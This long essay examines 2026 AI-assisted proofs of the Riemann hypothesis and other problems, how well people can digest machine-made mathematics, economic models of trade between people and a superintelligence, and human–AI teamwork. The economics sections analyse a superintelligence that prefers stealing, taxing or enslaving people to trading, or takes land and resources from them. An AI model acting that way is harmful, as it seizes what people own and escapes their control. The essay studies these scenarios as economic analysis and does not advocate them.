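Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis looked at first like such a case, because its 17 million lines of Lean came with no paper. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge said written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Some of that was padding. For example, the first theorem in one version began by observing that a number other than one-half must be more or less than one-half. Alpöge had not yet mastered all the mathematics in the proof, but expected others to simplify it massively and soon.

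Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a new Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that six kernels accepted it. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, estimated the new proof's length in pages by assuming the same ratio of lines to pages as the original, which was 14.7 million lines to 250,000 pages. The table also applies that ratio to the longer "readable" edition and adds the reading time for someone who reads one page an hour for 2,000 hours a year.

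| Version | Lines of Lean | Approximate pages | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17 million | 250,000 | 125 years |
| Readable edition | 300,000 | 5,100 | 2½ years |
| Compact edition | 76,000 | 1,300 | 8 months |

These page counts are very rough, because a line in the compact edition probably contains more of the proof than a line in the original. The readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one because it was written so that people could find their way around it, so the shortest version of a proof need not be the quickest to understand.

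Volunteers first tried to shorten the proof by deleting everything that the final theorems didn't use. According to Jay, this would have cut the code by at most about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled. The volunteers also found that the final argument took up only 6.6% of the code. Most of the rest built the tools it needed, including whole mathematical theories that Lean's library lacked. The original proof therefore used nearly all of its code, yet a complete rewrite proved the same results with less than 1% as much code.

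The length of a machine's first version of a proof is only an upper limit on how much people have to read. In this case the limit was more than a hundred times too high, and within a week of the release there was a version short enough for people to read. Other machine proofs may not shrink as much. People also had a machine's help in shortening this one, and without that help the 125-year version might have been the only one for a long time.

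Even a short proof has to make sense to somebody. The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes the proof in three steps. First, a long argument from number theory puts a limit on certain sums over the primes. Second, analysis shows that, given this limit, no zero can lie to the right of the line. Third, the function's symmetry rules out zeros to the left. Mathematicians understand the last two steps well, and nearly all the difficulty is in the first.

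Within two days of the release, Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide with three AI systems. The guide derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. A specialist could therefore explain quite early how the proof was organised and where the hard part was, but not yet why the hard part was true.

Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three AI-assisted proofs by how "digested" they were. The Euler proof, about the flow of fluids without friction, came first and already had a readable paper. The Navier–Stokes proof came second, with a clear strategy but a paper that still needed proper writing. The Riemann proof came last. All three had Lean versions, so the ranking measures something that a computer check doesn't.

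A readable paper can mislead too. Torres describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the written proof of OpenAI's earlier Navier–Stokes result did not correspond to the Lean proof. Someone could follow every line of such a paper without learning the argument that the computer checked.

Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, reports a common view among mathematicians that proofs were always a proxy for the real aim of human understanding. The proxy worked as long as nobody could produce a proof without understanding much of it. Sanderson proposes giving new "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit that new proofs have had. In mathematics, an argument is motivated if the reader can see why anyone would think of each step.

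### Reading the Unique Games proof

The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, implies that for many optimisation problems it is very hard to get even slightly closer to the best answer than standard methods do. OpenAI released a proof of it in October 2026. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards one for much of her career, tried to read it that night. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) includes some of the text messages she sent its author.

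Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without AI help. It cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied, even though known results seemed to show that it didn't. She asked OpenAI's model Astra what one central component was supposed to achieve, and it pieced the answer together from claims scattered across the paper. These are writing faults that an editor or a better model could fix.

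The proof's main idea was strange in a different way. It depends on a new error-correcting code, built recursively, instead of either of the two codes specialists would have expected. Moshkovitz called it "some alien craziness". But in one evening she had identified the new code, seen how it differed from the familiar ones and guessed that a proof using a more natural code might exist. A chimpanzee given a quantum mechanics textbook could not make comparable progress. She thought there was "a lot for us to learn from the aliens", which suggests she expected people to be able to understand at least some of their work.

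She is also one of the people best prepared to read that paper, and it was one of 372 results that OpenAI released on the same day. According to Aaronson, people appeared at the time to have understood almost none of them. He expects people to take years to digest the Riemann proof, because they work at what he calls "biological speeds". If machines keep producing results faster than people can absorb them, the share that anyone understands will fall, even if people are capable of understanding each one.

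### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Chess allows a more controlled test. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, published in PNAS in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked inside the program for ideas that human players lacked and tried to teach them to four top grandmasters.

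The researchers looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that accompanied its choice of one line of play over another, and called these patterns concepts. They kept a concept only if it seemed to be missing from human games and a weaker version of the network could learn it from examples. Four grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better in the final round than in the first, though by varying amounts.

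So people can learn some of what a far stronger player knows, even without an explanation in words, but how much they can learn is less clear. The study had only four players and no comparison group who practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the gain may have come from getting used to the exercise. The researchers had also excluded the concepts that the weaker network couldn't learn, which are the ones people would be least likely to learn. And finding AlphaZero's move in a prepared position is easier than recognising during a game that the idea applies.

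### Science as interpretation

Ted Chiang's short story "Catching Crumbs from the Table", which *Nature* published in 2000, is set in a world where people understand some of what greater minds produce but can't keep up. It is written as an editorial in a scientific journal that last received original research 25 years earlier. Enhanced "metahumans" now make the discoveries and share them through a direct neural link that ordinary people can't use. Human journals print second-hand accounts, translated into human language.

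Some scientists in the story give up. Others become interpreters, who study the translated papers or take metahuman devices apart to see how they work. The editor defends the interpreters, arguing that they add to human knowledge just as original research did, and that they may notice uses the metahumans have overlooked.

Rubinstein's guide and Moshkovitz's evening with the Unique Games paper are examples of this kind of work. Both could question a machine about what they were reading, which made the job much easier than it is for Chiang's scientists. Machines therefore already do part of the interpreting, the one scientific job Chiang's story leaves to people.

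## Whether such minds would gain by trading with people

The economic principle of comparative advantage gives a reason to think that people could be useful to a superintelligence even if it did everything better than they did. David Ricardo made the principle famous in 1817 with an example in which England trades cloth for Portuguese wine. Portugal needed fewer hours of work than England to make either one, but both countries still gained by specialising and trading.

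### A machine that is better at both jobs

Suppose that in an hour a person can write one page of software or cook one meal, while a machine can write 1,000 pages or cook 500 meals. The machine has an absolute advantage in both jobs, because it produces more in the same time.

To cook a meal, the machine gives up two pages it could have written in that time, while the person gives up only one. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in cooking, which means giving up less of other things to do it.

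Now let the person switch from software to cooking for an hour.

1. The person writes one page fewer and cooks one meal more.
2. The machine cooks one meal fewer and uses the time to write two more pages.
3. Together they have as many meals as before and one extra page.

Trading a meal for anything between one and two pages gives each side part of the extra page. At 1.5 pages per meal, the person gets 1.5 pages for an hour's cooking instead of the one page they could have written in that time. The machine writes those 1.5 pages in 5.4 seconds, which is 1.8 seconds less than the 7.2 seconds it would have needed to cook the meal.

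Both sides can gain only because the machine's lead is bigger in one job than in the other. If it were exactly a thousand times better at both, each side would give up one page to make a meal, and neither could gain by trading. The gain can also be tiny. If the machine trades 1.5 pages for each meal, eight hours of human cooking saves it about 14 seconds.

### When the theorem applies

The machine in the example has one hour to divide between two jobs, and the person is useful only because that hour is limited. Suppose instead that anybody can buy more machine time for $100 an hour. A machine-cooked meal then costs 20 cents, so nobody who just wants the meal will pay a person more than that for an hour's cooking. As machine time gets cheaper, the most a person can earn this way falls, although their comparative advantage stays the same. Twenty cents would still buy two pages of software,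 but it might not cover the rent on the kitchen.

Trade also has to take little time to arrange. Even if the person accepts one page per meal, the least worth accepting, the machine saves only 3.6 seconds. If ordering and checking the meal take more machine time than that, no exchange rate leaves both sides better off.

The theorem also compares trading with being left alone. The online essay *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that this comparison makes sense only if each side owns itself and can refuse to trade. In its version of Ricardo's story, a dictator of England conquers Portugal. The dictator would still want Portuguese workers to do whatever they did comparatively best, but whether they benefited would depend entirely on the dictator.

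Another online essay, *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, uses energy to illustrate why an AI might prefer conquest to trade. In its example, a person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person trades a video for two hamburgers, the AI gets the video for 10 joules instead of 20, saving 10 joules. If the AI takes the person's 10,000 joules instead, it gains a thousand times as much, enough to make 500 videos. If the AI lost only the trade when an attempt failed, it would gain more on average from attempting theft than from trading whenever its chance of success was better than one in a thousand.

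Countries rarely face such a temptation. Hardly any country is better than another at everything, and much of a country's value lies in its people and infrastructure, which an invader would damage.

### An economy in which computers can do all the work

The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, worked out what would happen to wages if machine time were limited at any moment but kept growing. For each kind of work, the model has

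X = L + Q/α

- X is the amount of work that gets done.
- L is the amount that people do.
- Q is the compute, or computing power, that goes into this kind of work.
- α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human work.

If replacing an hour of an accountant's work takes 50 units of compute, then 100 hours of human work and 500 units of compute produce as much accounting as 110 hours of human work. Because the output from compute is added to the output from human work, compute alone could also do all the accounting.

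Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every kind of work, which is how he defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that total compute grows without limit. He includes physical work, since computers can control machines, and therapy, because he thinks enough compute could make up for the missing human touch.

Restrepo then distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. The economy cannot keep growing without more bottleneck work. If the amount of this work stays fixed while everything else expands, its value rises without limit. He suggests energy production, food and science as examples. Supplementary work can stay fixed without holding back growth or becoming enormously expensive. Hospitality, crafts and the work of judges may be supplementary, and Restrepo suspects academic economics is too.

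People would eventually lose all the bottleneck work, although Ricardo's principle might seem to imply that they would keep some of it. If people did all the farming and AI did everything else, food would become more and more expensive compared with everything else, because compute would keep growing and the number of farmers would not. Eventually their food would cost more than food grown with compute, and somebody would automate farming. The same would happen to every other bottleneck.

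This is consistent with Ricardo's theorem, which requires only one of the two trading partners to specialise completely. When one partner is much larger, it makes both goods, and the amount of one good it gives up to make the other sets the price at which they trade. In the cooking example, if the machines want more meals than people can cook, they have to cook some themselves. A meal then sells for two pages, which is what a machine gives up to make one, so people get the whole gain from the trade and the machines get none.

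The same thing happens in Restrepo's whole economy if all work is bottleneck work. Output becomes

Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is now all the compute in the economy, H is the compute it would take to replace every worker, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Workers earn AH and the owners of compute earn AQ. The owners would earn exactly as much if nobody worked, which gives a precise sense to Restrepo's remark that people would not be missed ("Whether it is bad not to be needed"). A superintelligence that owned its compute would have no selfish reason to hire anyone.

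Such a mind could gain a little from supplementary work. Some of this work may never be worth automating, because so many people can do it that their wages stay below the cost of the compute, and a buyer saves money by hiring them. Some buyers may also want a person to do the work for its own sake ("Contributions that do not depend on being cleverer").

### Pricing an hour of human work

Once machines do some of a worker's hardest-to-replace work, Restrepo's wage equals the price of the compute that the worker saves. He cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, and in a later passage he uses 10^15 as the lower end. An H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, can do roughly 10^15. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), that was what customers were paying to rent one in mid-October. A worker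 whose job needed a whole brain's worth of computing would therefore earn:

| Operations per second in a brain | H100s needed | Hourly wage | Hourly wage if compute became ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 1 | $2.74 | $0.27 |
| 10^16 | 10 | $27.40 | $2.74 |
| 10^18 | 1,000 | $2,740 | $274 |

A worker could be destitute or very well paid, depending on which estimate of the brain is right. Using the median advertised price of $3.53 instead would raise every wage by 29%, a small change compared with that uncertainty.

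The table may also use the wrong measure, because the wage depends on the compute needed to do the job, which can be far less than the compute needed to imitate the person doing it. A pocket calculator does a clerk's long division with a minute fraction of the computation that goes on in the clerk's brain. On the other hand, chips rarely run at full speed, so replacing a brain could take two or three times as many chips as the table shows.

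Compute prices can change quickly too. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply in late 2026. In Restrepo's fully automated economy, a fall in the price of compute lowers everyone's real wages unless the things they buy become cheaper at the same rate.

Output in that economy grows as fast as compute, but wages level off, so labour's share of income tends to zero. If all work is bottleneck work, the share is

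H / (Q + H)

If eight billion brains each perform 10^16 operations a second, H is 8 × 10^25. Restrepo cites a 2023 estimate that the world's computers could perform about 10^21, which is 80,000 times less. If capacity doubled every year from then on, it would match H in just over 16 years, and labour would then get half of all income. Restrepo also cites 10^54 as a possible long-run figure, at which labour's share would be less than one part in 10^28.

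A tiny share of an enormous economy can still be a good income. Restrepo shows that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AGI. If they earned less, some of them could form a "no-AGI zone", produce what they used to produce and raise the economy's total output. That is impossible because a competitive economy already uses its resources to produce as much as it can.

That result doesn't protect every worker. If a shortage of compute holds automation back, Restrepo expects wages to change gradually. If the obstacle is working out how to automate each task, people with a particular skill may earn a large premium until machines can do the last task that requires it, when their wages suddenly drop.

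### Land, energy and wages too low to live on

A no-AGI zone would need farmland and energy, and the rest of the economy would also bid for them. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if such resources are scarce, though he expects AGI to help expand their supply. People own the land as well as their labour, so he argues that their combined income would still rise, but this would do little for those who own no land.

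Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) raise the same problem about rare earth minerals in *Discussion*, a published reply to Restrepo. They also object that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, although today's workers would start from a partly automated economy. Wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. The owners of AI might also become powerful enough to pay workers less than their work is worth, whereas Restrepo assumes they would pay its full value.

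Their last objection is more encouraging for workers, since replacing people stays expensive if compute does. They doubt that compute will keep growing so fast, because progress in chips has slowed. Microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004 but only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. Chips designed for AI have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits.

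Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, which Matthew Barnett wrote in January 2025, includes land in the calculation:

Y = A · L^a · K^b · W^c, with a + b + c = 1

Here A is the level of technology, L is labour (including AI workers), K is capital such as factories, and W is land, which nobody can make more of. If labour and capital both grow by a factor of *m*, wages change by a factor of *m*^(−c). A thousandfold increase in workers and factories therefore cuts wages in half if c is 0.1, and to about an eighth if c is 0.3.

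Better technology can offset this, and in the first case it only has to double. Barnett therefore thinks wages might rise for years after AGI arrives and fall later, as innovation approaches its physical limits. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about 10^129, which seems impossible.

When all workers are human, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because people die and labour becomes scarce again. AI workers would remove that limit, because they could keep working for a wage that covered only their electricity, while their demand for land made food more expensive. Barnett guessed that human wages had a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100. This is compatible with comparative advantage, which determines which job a person should do, not whether the job pays enough to eat.

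*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, a 2024 paper by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, contains a more hopeful model. If people can always do enough tasks that are too complex for machines, wages may rise forever. If people can handle only so much complexity and machines pass that limit, wages collapse. A superintelligence would make the second case much more likely.

People could still live well without wages. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect most people to become much better off, because they can also earn income from investments. The three founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, so they have an interest in the conclusion. Their forecast depends on people having investments and on whoever controls the machines continuing to pay the dividends.

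### Ants and horses

People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with us often point out that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) thinks they misunderstand why we don't. Ants could do plenty of things that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes or carrying glue into cracks. A colony of a million ants eats about two kilograms of food a day, so Grace guesses that $5 of sugar a day would be enough to hire one. The colony could probably keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean, a job for which human cleaners charge around $35 an hour.

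People can kill ants and take their crumbs, but they can't force ants to clean pipes. According to Grace, we don't trade with ants because we can't talk to them. We can't even offer them a plate of honey in the garden in exchange for leaving the kitchen. A superintelligence could talk to us, so the comparison with ants fails.

A creature that can talk may still have nothing to offer. Ants can get into places that people can't, but people may have no comparable ability to offer a superintelligence with good robots. Grace concedes that people will at some point be less useful to AI than ants could be to us, though perhaps not until well after AI becomes very powerful. She argues that even a creature with no skills can offer to move out of the way. But that offer is worth no more than the trouble of removing the creature by force, which shrinks as the other side gets stronger.

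Horses are a better test than ants because people could communicate with them and found them useful. A horse can learn to pull a plough and obey spoken commands. After tractors and cars took over most of their work, horses and mules could still pull a plough as well as before, but they were no longer worth feeding for it. The United States had about 26 million of them around 1915 and only about 3 million by 1960.

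*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* argues that comparative advantage never applied to horses, because they had not chosen to trade with their owners and couldn't stop. That seems right, which would mean that some people are wrong to take the horses' replacement by tractors as proof that comparative advantage fails. A horse that owned its pasture could have gone on eating the grass after the tractor arrived. People are in a better position than horses for as long as they own themselves and some property, and others respect that ownership.

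The essay was a response to Yudkowsky's argument that a superintelligence would not leave Earth even its tiny share of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compared this share to $77 of a billionaire's fortune, and said comparative advantage doesn't imply that people could do more with that sunlight than the superintelligence could. He made the same point about the European settlement of the Americas. Europeans could gain by trading with Native Americans, but the land could be worth more to them than the trade.

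### Thompson's game of trading and stealing

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Henry Thompson (2025) is more optimistic, even about a superintelligence that cares nothing for people. (He is not the Thompson who replied to Restrepo.) In his model, the superintelligence wants zinc that people own and chooses whether to buy it or take it. Thompson starts with people in a strong position and then weakens that position step by step.

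| People's position | The superintelligence's choices, from best to worst for it | When it holds back | What it then does |
|---|---|---|---|
| They can punish theft | Steal unpunished; trade; steal and suffer the punishment | Punishing costs people less than the theft does | Trades |
| They can flee to a rival superintelligence | Steal everything (S); skim some (T); steal from the fewer who remain (s); trade (E) | δ(S − s) ≥ S − T | Skims |
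| They can't punish it or leave | Steal everything (S); tax (T); steal from people who have stopped producing much (s); trade (E) | δ(S − s) ≥ S − T | Taxes |
| It has only one chance to take anything | Steal a large stock (S); trade (E); ignore people (I); steal a small stock (s) | β ≥ I/E | Pays in advance |

The discount factors δ and β measure patience as the value today of receiving one unit a period later. Suppose stealing everything brings in 100 in the first period and 10 in each later one, while taxing brings in 40 in every period. The condition becomes 90δ ≥ 60, so the superintelligence will tax if it values a gain next period at least two-thirds as much as the same gain today. Thompson expects a digital mind to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan.

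People do best when the superintelligence trades with them. They do worse when it skims from them or taxes them, worse still when they flee, and worst when they lose everything. Punishing theft is worthwhile only in the first case, because in the others the superintelligence is strong enough to withstand the punishment.

The last situation is modelled on bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule. People there could produce only what they needed to live on, which left almost nothing worth stealing, so bandits who wanted more had to pay in advance. In the model, if trading is worth 40 to the superintelligence and ignoring people is worth 20, it pays in advance when β is at least one half. Otherwise it ignores people, and they stay poor.

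Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three things at once:

- people can't credibly punish theft
- they have nowhere to flee
- the superintelligence is too short-sighted to care about what they might produce later

But avoiding the worst outcome is a low standard. In the second and third situations, the superintelligence never trades. Thompson also applies the model to slavery, where a patient owner would feed people, treat their illnesses and educate them as long as this increased what it could extract from them.

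### Whether people's output would be worth preserving

All of this assumes that the superintelligence gets less zinc if it ruins the people who produce it. Thompson defends the assumption with comparative advantage. A superintelligence that was better at producing zinc might still prefer to use its processing power on nanomachines or interstellar engineering and leave the zinc to people. But that shows only that human work has some value. The superintelligence would also have to value that work more than whatever else it could do with the land, energy and materials that people use.

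The result depends heavily on how much the superintelligence can earn after taking everything. Suppose it then runs the mines itself and earns 50 in each later period instead of 10. Taxing would now require 50δ ≥ 60, or a δ of at least 1.2. Since δ is always below 1, the superintelligence would take everything however patient it was. Greater patience would give it even more reason to replace people, because it would put more weight on the extra output in later periods.

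A rough calculation suggests that land could already support more mental work by powering chips than by feeding people, depending on how many chips it takes to match a brain. The world has about 1,700 square metres of cropland per person. A solar farm of that size would produce around 17 kilowatts averaged over the year, enough to run about a dozen H100s with their servers and cooling. If it takes ten H100s to match a brain, the chips make better use of the land, because they run all day and people work for about a third of it. If it takes a thousand, people make much better use of it. The calculation ignores the cost of the chips and panels, which is high today. But each generation of chips does more per watt, while the amount of food a person needs stays about the same.

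The threat to stop producing also works better for some goods than for others. A superintelligence can't steal software that nobody has written, but zinc ore is already in the ground. If the superintelligence can mine the ore without help, people gain nothing by refusing to dig.

Thompson briefly considers a superintelligence that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example by polluting. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, and that the greater the harm, the harder they would try to find a way to pay. They would still have to own something it wanted and could not just take.

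## What a person adds to a stronger machine's work

Besides trading with a more intelligent mind, people could work with it on the same problem, correcting its mistakes or suggesting where to look. Complementarity is a demanding standard because it requires a person and a machine together to do better than either could alone. A weak chess player with a strong program will beat other weak players, but the program might do even better without the player.

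### Two judges with different errors

Suppose a person and a machine each estimate how many days a bridge will take to repair, and neither tends to guess too high or too low overall. You combine their estimates by giving the person's a weight of *w* and the machine's a weight of 1 − *w*.

- s_h is the typical size of the person's errors (their standard deviation).
- s_m is the typical size of the machine's errors.
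- r is the correlation between them. It is 0 if the errors have nothing to do with each other and 1 if they always rise and fall together.

The variance of the combined answer, meaning its average squared error, is

V = w²s_h² + (1 − w)²s_m² + 2w(1 − w)r·s_h·s_m

To find the weight that makes V smallest, set its rate of change with *w* to zero and solve:

w = s_m(s_m − r·s_h) / (s_h² + s_m² − 2r·s_h·s_m)

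The denominator is the variance of the difference between the two answers, so it is positive unless they always agree. The sign of *w* therefore depends on the numerator, and the person's answer should get a positive weight only if r is below s_m/s_h.

If the errors are independent, the best weight on the person happens to equal the fraction by which the person reduces the machine's variance.

| Person's typical error, compared with the machine's | Best weight, and cut in variance, with independent errors | Correlation at which the best weight is zero |
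|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 1 |
| 2 times as large | 20% | 0.5 |
| 10 times as large | 1% | 0.1 |
| 100 times as large | 0.01% | 0.01 |

With a tenfold gap, the person cuts the variance by about 1% and the typical error by half a percent. Choosing the wrong weight can increase the error by far more. If the two are weighted equally, the typical error is five times that of the machine alone.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that human and machine judgments may be correlated, because both rely on the same literature, data and conventional assumptions. If a person's typical error is ten times the machine's, a correlation of 0.1 between their errors means that the person's judgment adds no accuracy to the machine's.

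Above that point, the best weight on the person's answer is negative. If the person tends to make the same errors as the machine, only larger, and answers 150 days when the machine answers 120, then both answers are probably too high and the best estimate is slightly below 120. The person's answer is useful again, but only if somebody knows the correlation accurately.

The model gives the person the same weight in every case. Someone who could tell when the machine was about to go wrong might add much more than 1%. Chess players have been trying to predict such errors since the late 1990s.

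### Chess with a computer's help

In "freestyle" chess, players may use computers during the game, and a human–computer team is called a centaur. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won a large online freestyle tournament in 2005 with three ordinary computers, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Their main skill was deciding what each program should examine.

The computer scientist Kenneth Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 performances by such teams, from eight tournaments held between 2005 and 2008, with 849 performances by chess programs, or engines, playing alone in the same years. Regan used a newer engine, Stockfish 4, to evaluate them all. Teams gave 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choice of move. But the teams' mistakes were slightly larger on average than the engines'. Stockfish also spent much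 less time on each move than the players had, so it may have been wrong about some of those mistakes. The evidence that people improved the play was therefore mixed, even in the centaurs' best years.

In correspondence chess, players have days to think about each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation lets them use engines. Wolff Morrow, a former United States correspondence champion, described his approach in *Talking modern correspondence chess* (Nastasio, 2018). He would play an engine's plans forward, assess the resulting positions, and force the engine to analyze moves it had passed over. He had used the same computer since 2008, which suggests that a player's method still mattered a good deal. But so many games were ending in draws that he did not expect this kind of chess to last much longer.

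*Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) gives an example of what a person could add to an engine's analysis. In one opening, the engines of the time recommended castling for White because this led to an endgame with an extra pawn, but that endgame was a draw. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, found a rook move that led to a winning endgame, too many moves ahead for the engines to find. Engines based on neural networks have since closed most such gaps. In the world final, Edwards took 37 moves to make an opponent, Sergey Osipov, advance a single pawn. The next step of the plan would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which the rules treat as a draw, so Edwards tried a different plan, and the game was still drawn.

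The Correspondence Chess League of America lists the results of every world final up to that one. Draws made up 26% of games in the first final, 43% in the tenth, 68% in the twentieth and 93% in the thirtieth. Edwards won the 32nd with two wins and 14 draws. According to The Spectator, one win came from an opponent's clerical error and the other was against a player who forfeited nearly every game. The other 120 games produced one ordinary win.

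*Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) gives the federation's result for the 33rd final as 126 draws and 10 wins. All 10 wins came because the former champion Aleksandr Dronov died during the event. The ten players who had not yet finished their games against him share the title, and the six who had already drawn with him came half a point behind. In the 34th final, 54% of the games had finished by August 2026, and all of them were draws, according to the following year's report (Tani, 2026).

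This doesn't prove that people add nothing, since chess may be too prone to draws for their contribution to show. But an unaided engine would only have to avoid losing to do as well as the finalists. In the 33rd final, an engine that drew every game and was still playing Dronov in 2025 would have been joint world champion.

### Experiments on human–AI teams

Chess is unusual because the machines are so far ahead. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together on a wide range of tasks. On average, teams beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but did 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Most of the AI was older software designed for a single task.

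When people were better than the AI on their own, the team beat both by an average of 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54.

One set of experiments, which used the same design for different tasks, shows the contrast well:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

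If the mistakes were independent, at least one partner would have been correct on about 95% of the birds and 88% of the reviews. The bird-watchers got most of the possible benefit, while the review-readers did worse with the AI's help than the AI did alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule it. If that is right, people lose the ability to correct a machine at about the time it becomes better than them at the task, well before it becomes a superintelligence.

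Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text and images. In *AutoAnalysis*, they had AI agents find the studies, read them and extract the numbers, and they checked 30 papers at each stage. By late October the agents had gathered 1,955 measurements from 420 papers. Teams beat people alone by 0.53 but did worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 measurements, because most experimenters never tested the AI by itself and so couldn't show whether people improved on what it did alone.

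In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that the experiments were unfair to people. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found that the typical participant did about 30 trials in one session, with no practice, and was never told which answers were right. Only 10 papers included any such feedback. Teams beat the better partner working alone by about 0.3 when participants had both feedback and an explanation of the AI's answer, but did worse by about 0.3 when they had explanations without feedback.

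The gain with feedback is uncertain, since the range of plausible values includes zero and no study had assigned feedback at random. Feedback is still a reasonable explanation, because a person can't learn when to overrule an adviser without finding out when the adviser was wrong. Finding out when a superintelligence was wrong would be easy for some work and nearly impossible for other work. The proof checker Lean can reject a faulty proof within hours, but a town might wait fifty years to find out whether it got good advice about flood defences.

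Berger and colleagues also note that combining independent human and AI judgments with a statistical formula reliably beats either partner alone. The two-judge model predicts this, and the formula prevents the person from choosing the wrong weight. In more than 95% of the experiments in the 2024 review, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned each partner separate parts of the job in advance, and their results were slightly positive but too few to mean much. The 2026 review also found better results where people and AI divided the work, though other differences between the studies might explain that.

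### Who did what in the proofs of 2026

Mathematicians and AI systems have divided their work in several ways. People did least in a result that Anthropic announced in August. Someone had asked an unreleased version of Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but found something new about the zeta function. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* describes the finding as AI's first major advance on the distribution of the primes. By Anthropic's account, Claude offered to write the paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman then studied the result and how it related to earlier work, while another employee, Eric Easley, worked with Claude on a Lean version.

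Alpöge contributed more to the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself. In a letter quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes noticing that two very different ideas worked together in a simplified "toy" problem. Alpöge guided Claude towards combining them, and then towards the right setting in which to try the same thing on the real problem. After that, Alpöge writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

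The letter gives one example of what Claude added. The proof derives from the mathematician Sergei Stepanov's argument for a version of the hypothesis about functions instead of whole numbers. His argument depends on multiplicity, or how many times over a function equals zero at a given point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, because finding one would be something like differentiating them. Claude suggested imitating multiplicity with a chain of operations called theta lifts, with as many links as the square root of the range of numbers under study, or about a thousand for primes up to a million.

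Claude had failed on the hypothesis in August and succeeded in November with Alpöge's guidance, which is weak evidence that the guidance mattered. Claude may have improved in between, and there were new ideas to work with, since Alpöge's timeline starts with OpenAI's announcement on 6 October about Stepanov's methods. The letter is also one participant's recollection of working with their employer's product.

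The human contribution to the Navier–Stokes result is easier to identify, because it came first. The equations include a term for an outside force acting on the fluid. Most experts left it out, assuming it would make no difference to whether a solution could blow up. According to Scientific American, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa realised they might be able to cause a blow-up with this term alone. Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge took up the approach with the help of language models, made slow progress for most of a year, and in August proved a blow-up for the Euler equations. OpenAI's agents then used the approach for Navier–Stokes. Quanta Magazine reports that both groups relied heavily on the two Spanish mathematicians' work, which had departed radically from the methods most others were using.

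Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents and had its proof within 88 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, that comes to 880,000 hours, or 440 years of full-time work for one person. Aaronson's *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) puts the cost of computing at $15 million or more.

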